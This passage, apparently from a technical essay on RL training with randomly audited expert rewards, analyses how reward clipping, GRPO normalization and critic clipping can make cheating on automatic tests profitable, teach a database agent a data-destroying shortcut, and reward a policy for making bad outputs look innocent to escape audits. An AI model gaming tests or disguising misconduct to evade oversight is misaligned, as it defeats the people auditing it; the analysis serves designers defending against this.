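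Replacing the clip with a smoother function doesn't solve the problem. Symlog, for example, never makes two different rewards equal, but training would still favor the summary if the code applied symlog to scaled rewards at a 5% audit rate. The summary would be worth 0.05 × ln(11), or about 0.12, while the analysis would be worth 0.3 × 0.05 × ln(61), or about 0.06. Pohlen and colleagues found a similar limit for compressing an agent's predicted future rewards. They prove that multiplying the predictions by a constant preserves the best policy in any task, but their proof for other increasing functions covers only tasks without randomness.

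At a constant audit rate, clipping the audit's weight, 1/p, instead of the whole scaled reward preserves the relative sizes of the grades. Lichtenberg and colleagues and Su and colleagues both study clips on the weight. At a 5% audit rate, capping 1/p at 10 before multiplying by the expert reward would halve every reward. The summary would count as 0.25 and the analysis as 0.45, which keeps them in the right order. Such a cap only changes the step size.

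Removing the reward clip may not be enough to preserve differences in the size of expert rewards in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can also erase them. Suppose the expert audits one response in a group of K, the response's scaled reward is Z > 0, and the other scaled rewards are zero. The group's mean is Z/K and its standard deviation is Z/√K, so the audited response's advantage is (K − 1)/√K for any Z. In a group of 16, expert rewards of 0.5 and 3 both produce an advantage of 3.75. At a 5% audit rate, about two-thirds of the groups of 16 that contain any audit contain exactly one. Li and colleagues prove that if the other rewards stay within a fixed range, even if they aren't zero, the advantage of a penalized response approaches −(K − 1)/√K as the penalty grows and goes no lower.

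A cap on gains makes an agent more cautious, which some designers may want. *Clipped Q-Learning* studies a cap on an agent's estimates of future value rather than on its reward. The cap makes the agent learn as if its most rewarding outcomes might become less reliable, and in experiments this improved its performance when the test environment differed from the training environment. A symmetric reward clip also limits losses, which makes the agent less cautious.

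### A rare disaster

Keep the effective cap of 0.5 and consider an AI agent that maintains databases. It can take a shortcut that usually saves time and earns +0.4 from the expert, but in 5% of cases the shortcut destroys data and earns −20. The agent can also decline to take it, for a reward of 0. The true average for the shortcut is

0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.62,

so declining is better. The clip leaves the 0.4 alone, because it is below the cap, and reduces the 20 to 0.5. The average becomes

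0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.5 = +0.355,

and training now teaches the agent to take the shortcut.

In 400 uses of the shortcut, the expert audits 20 on average. Of these, 19 go well and one destroys data. The 19 successes have a scaled reward of +8 each, or +152 in total. The disaster has a scaled reward of −400, which brings the sum to −248, or −0.62 per use. The clip changes −400 to −10, so the disaster counts for little more than one ordinary success, and the sum becomes +142.

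Without the clip, the shortcut is worth taking only if the risk of disaster is below about 2%, but clipping makes training favor it at any risk up to 44%. The expert can't fix this by giving a harsher penalty, since −20 and −2,000 both count as −0.5 after clipping.

Rare disasters also cause a problem in the unclipped run, but more data reduces it. In a batch of 1,000 uses of the shortcut, the expert audits 2.5 disasters on average. About 8% of batches contain no audited disaster, and training on those batches makes the agent more likely to take the shortcut. Batches with more audited disasters than average have a stronger opposite effect, so over many batches the agent learns to decline. In the clipped run, the average favors the shortcut, so more batches make the agent learn it more reliably.

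### Unequal audit rates

A designer may audit some outputs more often than others because experts in one field charge less than experts in another, or because some outputs look more suspicious. Dividing each reward by the audit rate for its output keeps the average right. A shared clip bound breaks this, because it caps the original reward at a different level for each audit rate.

Suppose the expert audits half of one group of outputs and 1% of another, and the clipping bound is 1. An expert reward of +1 is scaled up to +2 in the first group and +100 in the second, and the clip cuts both to +1. The average per output is then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first group and 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 in the second. Identical expert rewards therefore count 50 times as much in the group that the expert audits more often.

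Suppose half the prompts ask for code and are audited at a rate of 50%, and half ask for legal advice and are audited at a rate of 1%. One style of answer earns +1 on legal prompts and −0.1 on coding prompts, while the alternative earns 0 on both, so the first style is better by 0.45 on average. When a legal answer is audited, its reward is scaled up to 100 and then clipped to the bound of 1, so it contributes only 0.01 on average across legal prompts. The coding penalty is scaled to −0.2, which is within the bound, so it still counts in full. The first style's overall average falls to −0.045, and training drops it even though it is better.

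Clipping is more dangerous when the audit rate depends on something the policy can control. Suppose the designer audits suspicious-looking outputs at 50% and all others at 1%, and the expert gives every bad output −1. Without a clip, the scaled-up penalty for a bad output averages 1 however it looks. With a clip at 1, the average falls to 0.5 for a suspicious-looking bad output and 0.01 for an innocent-looking one, so a policy can avoid 98% of the penalty by making its bad outputs look innocent.

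Wang and colleagues found a first sign that policies respond to audit rules. In one of their schemes, the trusted judge checked a response whenever one learned reward model scored it above a second model by more than a fixed amount. During training, slightly more responses than expected landed just below that threshold. The scheme never audited those responses, so no weighting could have corrected the problem. When every audit rate is above zero, dividing expert rewards by the audit rate removes the incentive to avoid audits on average, but a shared clip bound brings it back.

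Neither a higher learning rate nor Adam can restore the balance between the groups. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested this in a related setting, with three data sources that had unequal weights in the loss because their numerical scales differed. Adam rescaled the combined gradient, but the sources still converged in an order that depended on their scales. With a loss that removed the effect of scale, all three reached the target accuracy together in about ten steps. Averaging over a batch fixes the relative weights before the optimizer uses the gradient, and reward clipping happens before that averaging.

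## When a clipped penalty leaves cheating profitable

A reward clip is most dangerous when every output also gets an automatic reward, because the clip usually leaves that reward unchanged but shrinks the expert's scaled-up corrections. Suppose an automatic test gives the reward a to every answer that passes, whether the answer is correct or cheats. An honest failure, which fails the test without cheating, gets a lower reward, b. The expert audits passing answers at rate p, confirms the correct ones and wants each cheating answer to get a reward of t.

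Under the correction form, a cheating answer that escapes the audit keeps a, and one that the expert catches receives

a + (t − a)/p.

Without a clip, the average reward over caught and uncaught cheats is t. As long as t is below b, the policy does better by failing honestly than by cheating.

### The average reward for cheating

Now add a reward clip whose bound c is at least a. It doesn't affect uncaught cheats, but it raises a caught cheat's reward to −c if that reward was lower. The average reward for cheating becomes

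m = (1 − p)a + p · max(−c, a + (t − a)/p).

If the clip changes the penalty, this simplifies to m = (1 − p)a − pc. Cheating then pays more than honest failure unless c is at least

((1 − p)a − b)/p = (a − b)/p − a.

This break-even bound equals the penalty for a caught cheat when the designer sets t = b, so that cheats earn exactly as much as honest failures. Any clip that reduces that penalty therefore makes cheating the better option.

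Li and colleagues used t = 2b − a, which is as far below the reward for failing, b, as a is above it. They chose it because GRPO compares answers within a group. If every passing answer in a group is a cheat and the rest are honest failures, auditing all the passing answers with this t reverses the advantages, while t = b only reduces them to zero. The expert's correction lowers the average reward for cheating by a − t without a clip and by p(a + c) with one. Setting t = 2b − a leaves some room for a clip, because cheating only breaks even with failing when the clip has removed half of the correction.

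### Two worked cases

In Countdown-Code, the number task described earlier, a = 1.2, b = 0.2, t = −0.8 and p = 0.28. A caught cheat receives −5.94. Clipping at 5 changes this to −5 and raises the average reward for cheating from −0.8 to −0.54, still well below the 0.2 for an honest failure. The two rewards would be equal with a clipping bound of 2.37.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 also lowers the reward for passing from 1.2 to 1. Of 100 cheating answers, 72 on average escape the audit and get +1, while 28 get −1, for an average of 0.44 per answer. An honest failure gets 0.2, so training now favors cheating over failing honestly.

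The other environment uses LeetCode programming problems. A model can cheat there by writing its own test function, which the grader runs in place of the real tests. The settings are a = 3.5, b = 0.5, t = −2.5 and p = 0.33, so the corrected reward for a caught cheat is −14.68 before clipping. The average reward for cheating is −0.96 with a clip at 10 and +0.70 with a clip at 5, compared with 0.5 for failing. The break-even bound is 5.59.

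| Clip bound | Average for cheating, Countdown-Code | Average for cheating, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.80 | −2.50 |
| 10 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| 5 | −0.54 | +0.70 |
| 2 | +0.30 | +0.68 |
| 1 | +0.44 | +0.34 |
| *Honest failure, for comparison* | *+0.20* | *+0.50* |

In LeetCode, a clip at 1 makes cheating unprofitable again. When c lies between b and a, an uncaught cheat gets c instead of a, and the average reward for cheating is (1 − 2p)c, which is less than 0.5 when c is below 1.47. But a clip at 1 also reduces the reward for a correct answer, so solving a problem earns only 0.5 more than failing it, instead of 3 more.

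These figures are calculations, not training results. Li and colleagues list a limit on gradient size and PPO's limit on policy changes among their settings, but no reward clip. One of their LeetCode schemes gave cheats the same rewards as a floor of −2.5 would have. It audited passing answers at random and gave caught cheats −2.5 without dividing by p, so the average reward for cheating was +1.52. Cheating persisted in all three runs, but those runs also divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the small penalty. The formula doesn't apply to schemes that audit some cheats more often than others, and one of those schemes removed cheating with the same −2.5 penalty.

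### Which problems the policy would cheat on

In every row of the table, a correct answer still earns more than the average cheat. Whether the policy gains by cheating therefore depends on how often it can solve the problem honestly. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability q is worth qa + (1 − q)b. If c is at least a and the clip reduces the penalty, this exceeds the average reward for cheating when

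q > 1 − p(a + c)/(a − b).

For LeetCode with a clip at 5, the threshold is 6.5%, so the policy gains by cheating only on problems that it almost never solves. For Countdown-Code with a clip at 1, which also caps the reward for passing, the threshold is 30%.

At lower audit rates, a model could learn to cheat even on problems it can usually solve. With the LeetCode rewards and OpenRLHF's default bound of 10, an honest attempt must succeed at least 77.5% of the time to match the expected reward of cheating at a 5% audit rate, and at least 95.5% of the time at a 1% rate.

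### How the break-even bound grows

The break-even bound, (a − b)/p − a, grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. At the audit rates in the table below, halving the rate slightly more than doubles the bound.

| Audit rate | Break-even bound, Countdown-Code | Caught cheat's unclipped reward, Countdown-Code | Break-even bound, LeetCode | Caught cheat's unclipped reward, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 | −18.8 | 26.5 | −56.5 |
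| 5% | 18.8 | −38.8 | 56.5 | −116.5 |
| 1% | 98.8 | −198.8 | 296.5 | −596.5 |

A bound of 10 is enough to deter cheating in Countdown-Code at a 10% audit rate, but not at 5%. With the LeetCode rewards, that bound is too low even at a 10% audit rate.

Economists use the same relationship to study inspections and fines. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the probability of monitoring needed to deter an offense equals the gain from the offense divided by the penalty. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies people who game an automated decision, and there the loss from being caught has to exceed the gain divided by the audit rate. For a policy in training, the gain from an uncaught cheat is a − b. Being caught changes its reward from a to −c, a loss of a + c. Deterrence therefore requires

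p > (a − b)/(a + c).

Solving the break-even condition for p instead of c gives the audit rate a fixed clip requires. With a bound of 10, the rate must exceed 8.9% in Countdown-Code and 22.2% in LeetCode. With a clip at 1 in Countdown-Code, it must exceed 40%; Li and colleagues used 28%.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves that an inspector who raises a penalty can lower the audit probability by the same factor without changing the expected penalty. A clip that lowers the penalty requires more frequent audits to keep the expected penalty the same. If expert time is the main expense, a tight clip can be costly even when the designer notices the problem and adds audits to compensate.

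### Why a higher learning rate doesn't help

When a clip shrinks every reward by the same factor, a higher learning rate can restore the original steps. Here the clip shrinks the penalty and leaves the cheap reward whole. Let k be the fraction of the expert's average correction that survives the clip. The average reward for cheating is then

m = (1 − k)a + kt.

In LeetCode with a clip at 5, k is about 0.47, so training gives slightly more weight to the test's reward of 3.5 than to the expert's −2.5. A higher learning rate multiplies the whole gradient, including the part from the test's reward, so cheating still earns more than failing and the policy learns to cheat sooner.

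Moya and colleagues prove a related condition for idealized training with continuous, noiseless steps. Their update is the sum of the gradient of the automatic checker's reward and an audit correction multiplied by a strength λ. If the audits cover all the cheats, cheating becomes less likely only when the correction outweighs the checker reward's effect in favor of cheating. Raising λ strengthens only the correction, while raising the learning rate speeds up both parts equally. Clipping the penalty weakens the correction, as lowering λ would.

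As in the database example, a harsher penalty from the expert doesn't help, because t drops out of the formula once the clip reduces the penalty. The clipped reward also gives the policy no incentive to choose minor cheating over serious cheating. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes the same property in a reward that deducts points for each fault in an answer. Once the total deduction reaches its limit, further faults don't lower the reward.

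Clipping can also reward bad behavior in tasks without random audits if it reduces one large loss but leaves several smaller gains intact. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward an AI agent at each step for changes in a progress score between 0 and 1. In most of their settings, they clip each change to between −0.3 and 0.3. Without the clip, an agent gains nothing by undoing and redoing its work, because the loss and the gains cancel.

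In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent has met four conditions and then breaks one that two others depend on. With the decay parameter in their formula set to 1, the score falls from 1 to about 0.38, but the clip limits the loss to 0.3. If the agent repairs the mistake in one step and verifies the result in the next, the score rises to 0.75 and then to 1. The clipped rewards for these steps are 0.3 and 0.25, so the agent returns to its starting point with a net reward of 0.25. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can stop gains and losses from cancelling out, and they don't claim that their reward preserves the best policy.

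A designer can look for such flaws before training by calculating which behavior earns more reward. *HERALD* (2026) does this for models that search for information and cite it, comparing the rewards for pairs of answers to see whether breaking a rule earns more than following it. It also warns that other parts of a reward, such as savings on tool use, can offset a penalty for cheating. In an audited run, the cheap reward can likewise offset a clipped penalty.

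### The penalty for leaving the starting model

A clipped correction loses weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as with DeepSpeed-Chat's clip. This penalty is usually a coefficient β times the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs. According to *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), many implementations subtract this penalty from the reward before computing advantages. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists the clip range and the KL coefficient as separate settings, so tightening the clip doesn't reduce β.

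*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. It multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(R/β), where R is the output's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Compared with the starting model, the odds of cheating rather than failing honestly change by a factor of

exp((m − b)/β).

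With the LeetCode rewards, m − b is −3 without a clip and about −1.46 with a clip at 10. If β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of cheating by 0.05 without the clip and by 0.23 with it. The clip therefore has about the same effect here as doubling β. The optimal policy also cheats more if the starting model cheats often.

Halving β would roughly restore the pressure against cheating, but it would also double the pressure toward correct answers, which the clip had left unchanged. With a clip at 5, m − b is positive, so lowering β makes cheating more likely. Li and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 in LeetCode. At that value, even an advantage of 0.2 for cheating would almost completely determine the optimal policy.

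### A similar limit inside GRPO

Even without a reward clip, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation limits the penalty, as shown earlier. Li and colleagues give an example that uses the Countdown-Code rewards and a group of four cheats and four honest failures. If the expert catches one cheat, that cheat's reward of −5.94 becomes an advantage of −2.42, while each uncaught cheat gets +0.59 and each honest failure gets +0.17.

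Li and colleagues then added up the advantages of the cheats, divided by the group size, and averaged over the possible audits. The result was +0.016 with random audits, compared with −0.468 when the expert audits every passing answer. Random audits would therefore push the policy slightly toward cheating, even though the average reward for cheating is −0.8. Without the division by the standard deviation, random and full audits both give −0.25.

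### One-sided clips

A clip can have only an upper limit. In the two worked cases, an upper limit at or above a would change nothing, and cheating would still average t, because the expert audits only passing answers and never raises their rewards.

An upper limit on the reward weakens the policy's incentive to produce good answers that the test rejects but the expert would accept. Suppose the test gives 0 to a correct answer in an unusual format, and the expert would give it 1. At a 5% audit rate, the corrected reward is 20 when the answer is audited. An upper limit of 5 reduces the answer's average reward from 1 to 0.25. The penalties for cheating keep their full size, so an upper limit is safer than a symmetric clip if cheating is the designer's main concern.

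Using only a lower limit doesn't change the cheating problem, because the formula for m depends only on the lower limit when c is at least a. Some reward functions limit penalties far more tightly than gains. *IMPALA* (2018), which describes a system for training agents on many machines, used one for a set of 30 tasks in a 3D environment. The function compresses rewards to between −1 and 1, then multiplies positive values by 5 and negative values by 0.3, so its output lies between −0.3 and 5.

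This function was part of an experiment with game-like tasks, and it would work badly with audits. Applied to the corrected rewards in Countdown-Code, it would turn 1.2 into about 4.2, the honest failure's 0.2 into about 1, and the caught cheat's −5.94 into −0.3. Cheating would then average about 2.9, nearly three times the reward for honest failure.

### Clipping only the correction

The code could instead clip the expert's correction before adding it to the cheap reward. With a bound of d on the correction, the average reward for cheating is

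a − min(a − t, pd).

Clipping only the scaled correction leaves the cheap reward intact, and any correction smaller than pd before scaling has its full effect on average. But it deters cheating less than clipping the whole reward at the same bound, because a caught cheat's reward can fall only to a − d instead of −d. The break-even bound is therefore higher by a, at (a − b)/p, which is 3.57 in Countdown-Code and 9.09 in LeetCode. With a bound of 5 in LeetCode, cheating earns an average reward of 1.85, compared with 0.70 when the code clips the whole reward.

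Capping the audit weight, 1/p, gives the designer more control than clipping the reward, because the penalty still depends on t. In LeetCode, the weight is about 3.03. If it is capped at 2, a caught cheat receives 3.5 + 2 × (−2.5 − 3.5) = −8.5, and cheating averages −0.46. If a lower cap made cheating profitable, the designer could compensate by lowering t. Lowering t has no effect once a reward clip has reduced the penalty.

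However, the designer can't avoid large penalties this way. If uncaught cheats keep a reward of 3.5 and the expert catches a third of all cheats, caught cheats must receive less than about −5.6 on average, or cheating will earn a higher average reward than failing.

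## What clipping does to value targets

Dividing expert rewards by the audit rate makes the critic's task harder too, because its value targets include those rewards. Suppose the expert audits p = 1% of responses and would give r = 1 to every response to a certain kind of prompt. If training uses no other reward, the value target for these prompts is r/p = 100 for one response in a hundred and 0 for the rest. The average is 1, so the critic should predict 1.

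Training on the squared error leads to this value because the mean of the targets minimizes the average squared error. But the steps are very uneven, because when the prediction is 1, a target of 100 causes an upward step 99 times as large as the downward step caused by a target of 0. Spot-checked rewards are very sparse, and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that critics for language models already become numerically unstable when rewards are sparse.

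Developers use several kinds of clipping to steady the critic. The names are easy to confuse, but the operations lead to different predictions in this example:

| Operation | Setting | Prediction the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | | 1 |
| Clip the value target | Limit of 10 | 0.1 |
| Clip the error | Threshold of 1 | 0.01 |
| PPO's value clipping | Limit of 0.2 | Between 0.02 and 1 in the calculation below |
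| Clip each reward before adding them up | Bound of 10 | 0.1 |

### Clipping the target

Code that limits value targets to between −L and L changes the target of 100 to L and leaves the zeros alone. The mean of the clipped targets is

p · min(r/p, L) = min(r, pL),

which is 0.1 when L = 10. This is the effective cap that a reward clip with the same bound would impose.

Some critics have a limit of this kind built in. A categorical critic assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values, such as 51 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10, and predicts their weighted average. If a target lies beyond the end of the list, the training code assigns it to the last value. A target of 100 therefore counts as 10, and the critic again learns 0.1, even with no clipping setting in the configuration. Extending the list to 100 solves the problem. The wider spacing between values doesn't shift the average, because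 the code splits each target between the two nearest values so that their weighted average equals the target.

Compressing the targets also lowers the critic's prediction. The symlog transformation described earlier turns a target of 100 into ln(101), or about 4.6. A critic trained with squared error on the compressed targets learns their mean, 0.046, and reversing the transformation gives a prediction of about 0.047.

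### Clipping the error

DQN, the Atari program, limits the error, which is the difference between the target and the prediction. An error of 99 has the same effect on the critic as an error of 1. This gives the same gradient as training on the Huber loss, which Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, define for a threshold d as

error² if |error| ≤ d, and 2d|error| − d² otherwise.

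The slope of this function grows with the error up to the threshold and stays constant beyond it.

To find what the critic learns, let v be its prediction and suppose that v lies between 0 and d. An unaudited response has an error of −v, which is within the threshold. An audited one has an error of r/p − v, which is far beyond it. The average loss is

(1 − p)v² + p[2d(r/p − v) − d²].

Its derivative with respect to v is 2(1 − p)v − 2pd, which is zero at

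v = pd/(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and d = 1, the prediction is about 0.0101, roughly a hundredth of the correct value.

The formula doesn't contain the expert reward r, because r appears in the loss only in the term 2dr, which doesn't depend on v. Expert rewards of 1 and 1,000 therefore lead to the same prediction. The formula holds whenever r is at least pd/(1 − p). The critic learns smaller rewards correctly because their errors stay within the threshold.

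If the expert likes some responses and dislikes others, the critic in effect counts votes. Let f be the share of responses that the expert would reward, with penalties for the rest. If every audited error is beyond the threshold, the critic learns

v = pd(2f − 1)/(1 − p).

The database agent's shortcut, which earns +0.4 in 95% of cases and −20 in the other 5%, has a true average reward of −0.62. At a 5% audit rate and a threshold of 1, the critic's value for the shortcut is 0.05 × 0.9/0.95, or about +0.047.

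Statisticians use the Huber loss to keep a few extreme observations from dominating an estimate. Patterson, Liao and White give a good reason to want this in reinforcement learning. An agent walking along a cliff needs to learn that stepping off is worse than going on, but not exactly how much worse. With squared errors, the critic uses much of its limited capacity to fit the size of the penalty, which makes its predictions elsewhere worse. This argument doesn't apply to spot checks, because there the extreme targets contain all of the expert's information and the ordinary targets are zeros that stand for missing audits.

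Patterson and colleagues also note that DQN-style code applies the Huber function to each error separately, and they propose applying it to the average error in each state instead. If the critic can represent every state separately, this leaves the correct prediction unchanged, because the average error at that prediction is zero. In the example, errors of +99 and −1 average to zero when v = 1, so there is nothing to clip. Their method must train a second function to estimate the average error, which can't be determined from a single sample. In their experiments, it did better than existing algorithms that clip individual errors.

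### PPO's limit on how far a prediction moves

PPO's value clipping works differently from both of these. It leaves the target and the error at full size and restricts how far the prediction can move while the critic trains on one batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found it in the standard PPO code, although the paper that introduced PPO had described ordinary squared-error training. Let v_old be the prediction when the program collected the batch, v the current prediction and R the value target. The loss is

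max[(v − R)², (clip(v, v_old − ε, v_old + ε) − R)²].

The standard code used the same number for ε as for PPO's limit on policy changes. But as Shen and colleagues point out, the policy limit applies to a ratio of probabilities, while the critic's limit is in units of value. Common defaults such as 0.2 are therefore tight limits for a critic whose targets reach 100.

When v is outside the allowed range, the clipped prediction stays constant as v changes, so the gradient vanishes if the second term is the larger one. If v has risen above v_old + ε, this happens when R is above the midpoint between v and v_old + ε. If v has fallen below v_old − ε, it happens when R is below the midpoint between v and v_old − ε.

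With v_old = 0 and ε = 0.2, a target of 100 pushes the prediction up with a full-size gradient until it passes 0.2, and has no effect while the prediction is above 0.2. The targets of 0 still pull the prediction down, because for them the unclipped term is larger.

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) observe in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that the clip can't affect the first gradient step on a batch, since v equals v_old at the start. A large first step can carry the prediction far past the limit, so value clipping doesn't protect the critic from a target of 100 on that step.

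*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the loss with a minimum in place of the maximum, which would reverse the clip's intended effect in any code that followed the formula. Once the prediction had risen past the limit, the target of 100 could keep pushing it up, while the zeros would no longer pull it down.

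### Frequent and rare audits

The standard loss can leave the critic correct or make it badly wrong, depending on how many audits a batch contains. To see why, suppose the critic stores one prediction v for this kind of prompt and makes several passes over each batch in small steps. Without the clip, a batch would move v a fraction α of the way to the batch's average target. With the clip, v stops after moving about ε, because targets beyond that limit no longer contribute any gradient and the gradients from the other targets move v back.

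If each batch contains 10,000 such responses, the expert audits about 100 of them. The batch's average target has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. With ε = 0.2, a critic that starts at 0 needs at least five batches to reach 1. If the expert reward were 20, it would need at least 100 batches to reach 20. The policy changes during this time, so a slow critic may lag behind it. But once the prediction is near the correct value of 1, few batch averages differ from it by more than 0.2, and it settles around 1.

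Now suppose each batch contains only ten such responses. About 90.4% of batches then have no audit, and in those the prediction falls by αv. The other 9.6% have an average target of at least 10. With α = 0.1, one of these batches would raise a small prediction by about 1, but the clip limits the rise to 0.2. The clip doesn't affect the falls because they are too small to reach its limit.

Let u be the probability that a batch contains at least one audit, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n responses. The prediction stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

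uε = (1 − u)αv, so v = uε/[(1 − u)α].

For ten responses this gives 0.21. The next table shows the average prediction for other batch sizes, with p = 0.01, r = 1, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1. The formula doesn't apply for 100 responses because one audit isn't enough to reach the limit, so that entry comes from balancing the moves for each possible number of audits.

| Responses of this kind per batch | Average audits per batch | Average prediction (correct value 1) |
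|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With one response per batch, u equals p and the formula becomes p(ε/α)/(1 − p), which is the result for error clipping with a threshold of ε/α. So when audits are rare, PPO's value clipping has the same flaw as error clipping, and the prediction no longer depends on the size of the expert reward.

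The problem appears only if a single audit would move the prediction by more than ε. Near v = 0 that move is about αr/(pn), so with these settings the clip matters for batches with fewer than 50 similar responses. A critic that learns more slowly can avoid the problem, and one that takes a single gradient step per batch never triggers the clip.

These figures assume an idealized critic. A neural critic shares its parameters across prompts, so audits of similar prompts can partly replace audits of the same prompt, and n should include all responses the critic treats alike. The idealized model also leaves out optimizers such as Adam and the large first step that can overshoot the limit.

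### Experiments with value clipping

The published comparisons of value clipping date mostly from 2020 to 2023, and none used rewards scaled up for rare audits. They do show how much a designer would lose by turning value clipping off in ordinary training.

In the largest study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. For each group of related settings, they drew random combinations and trained each with three random seeds. They then compared the 95th percentile of performance for each value of a setting, which approximates the result of tuning the other settings in the group. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. The Huber loss did worse than squared error on all five robots at every threshold. They recommended against using either value clipping or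 the Huber loss.

Engstrom and colleagues tested value clipping together with reward scaling, network initialization and a declining learning rate. They ran all 16 on–off combinations on two simulated walking robots, using five seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. They found that the other three settings were necessary for the highest rewards, but didn't list value clipping as necessary.

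The StarCraft experiments by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues were more favorable to value clipping. Teams of agents trained without policy or value clipping did poorly on all six maps in the comparison. Policy clipping was essential, and adding value clipping improved the results on some maps. The researchers linked this to earlier observations that value clipping may help only when the critic's estimates are very noisy. Spot-checked rewards also make the targets noisy, but in the calculation above the noise comes from rare audits, and the clip reduces it by discarding most of what those audits contribute.

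There is less evidence for language models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested which combinations of settings kept training stable. Value clipping was compatible with reward scaling but conflicted with normalizing and clipping the advantages. Their final recipe clips the critic's loss. They used short runs on part of their data and were looking for stability more than for the best final model. Shen and colleagues (2026) describe value clipping as a stabilization detail that many implementations omit.

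Garg and colleagues tried to explain why PPO's clips help. They found that a few very large values increasingly dominated PPO's gradients during training, and that the clips partly offset this. They then replaced the clips on the policy, the critic and the gradient with a robust average, which splits a batch into blocks, averages the gradient within each block and takes a kind of median of the block averages. On seven of eight simulated robots, this method came close to standard PPO's performance.

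This replacement would be a poor choice for spot-checked rewards. If most blocks contain no audited response, the median of the blocks is barely affected by the blocks that do. Garg and colleagues also improved performance on five of the eight robots by limiting large negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each robot. In their experiments, the critic tended to overrate actions with negative advantages. In a spot-checked run, the largest negative advantages can come from caught cheats, and limiting them would weaken the penalty for cheating.

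### Clipping rewards before adding them up

In tasks with several steps, the value target is a sum of rewards, so clipping each reward can give a different result from clipping the sum. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, the expert values each step at 1, and each step has an independent 10% chance of being audited. Audited steps get a scaled reward of 10, and the rest get 0. Clipping rewards at 10 changes nothing, and the critic learns the correct total, 20. Clipping the target at 10 reduces the total of every episode with more than one audit to 10. Since 87.8% of episodes have at least one audit, the critic learns a value of 8.78.

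At an audit rate of 1%, both clips do harm. The reward clip cuts each scaled reward from 100 to 10, so the total averages 2. The target clip leads to a prediction of 1.82.

If the training code clips rewards before it computes anything else, the clipping also affects the policy directly, because the policy and the critic both learn from the clipped rewards. The critic can then predict those rewards perfectly while the policy is trained toward the wrong objective. Clipping the target, the error or the change in the prediction leaves the rewards intact, so the policy's objective is still correct. Whether training achieves that objective depends on how the algorithm uses the critic.

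### When a wrong critic misdirects the policy

A wrong critic does the least harm when the algorithm only subtracts the critic's prediction from the full sum of later rewards. Subtracting it doesn't change the average policy gradient, so a prediction of 1, 0.01 or 500 adds no bias.

It can add noise, but with scaled rewards a prediction that is too low adds very little. If the critic predicts b, the average squared advantage in the running example is

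r²/p − 2rb + b².

The average squared advantage is 99 when the critic correctly predicts 1, and 99.98 when it predicts 0.01 because of error clipping. At a 1% audit rate, even a perfect critic removes only about 1% of the noise, because nearly all of it comes from the random choice of what to audit. A prediction of 500 would add about 249,000 to the average squared advantage.

PPO weakens this guarantee somewhat. Its limit on policy changes depends on the sign of the advantage, so a wrong prediction can change which updates the limit blocks. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this distortion in a small eight-step task. With 64 updates per batch, it was about five times as large with a slow critic as with a fast one. With 16 updates, the policy limit never took effect.

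In Q-learning, the method behind DQN, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, so an error in the critic's predictions changes the agent's choice if it changes which action ranks highest. With error clipping, the database agent's critic predicts +0.047 for the shortcut and 0 for declining, so the agent takes the shortcut. If all the predictions were too small by the same factor, the agent would still choose correctly because their order would be the same.

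Many PPO implementations fall between these cases because they use generalized advantage estimation (GAE). GAE mixes the rewards that actually arrive with the critic's predictions for later states. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. Suppose the only reward, R, arrives m steps after the current one, and the critic predicts V for every state in between. Without discounting, GAE credits the current action with

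(1 − λᵐ)V + λᵐR,

minus the critic's prediction for the current state. That last prediction cancels on average, like any other baseline. The predictions for later states don't cancel, because the current action affects which states come next.

At λ = 1, the formula contains only the actual reward. Su and colleagues prove that the critic's error then adds no bias to the average policy gradient, if the code uses the correct value at the end of the episode. This also holds at any λ if the episode has only one step. In a numerical check with two steps, the bias from the critic's error disappeared at λ = 1, but errors from finite batches and reused data remained.

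Language models often don't meet this condition. PPO treats each token as a step, and the main reward arrives at the last token. Zheng and colleagues used λ = 0.9 in most of their experiments, which gives the actual reward a weight of about 0.5% for a token 50 steps before the end. The critic's predictions supply the rest.

The LeetCode rewards from the previous section show how serious this can be. There, an uncaught cheat gets 3.5, the 33% of cheats that the expert catches get −14.68, and honest failure gets 0.5. Suppose the critic trains on full returns with an error threshold of 1. Once the model has started to cheat, the same balance of errors as before gives a prediction of

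3.5 − 0.33/0.67 ≈ 3.01.

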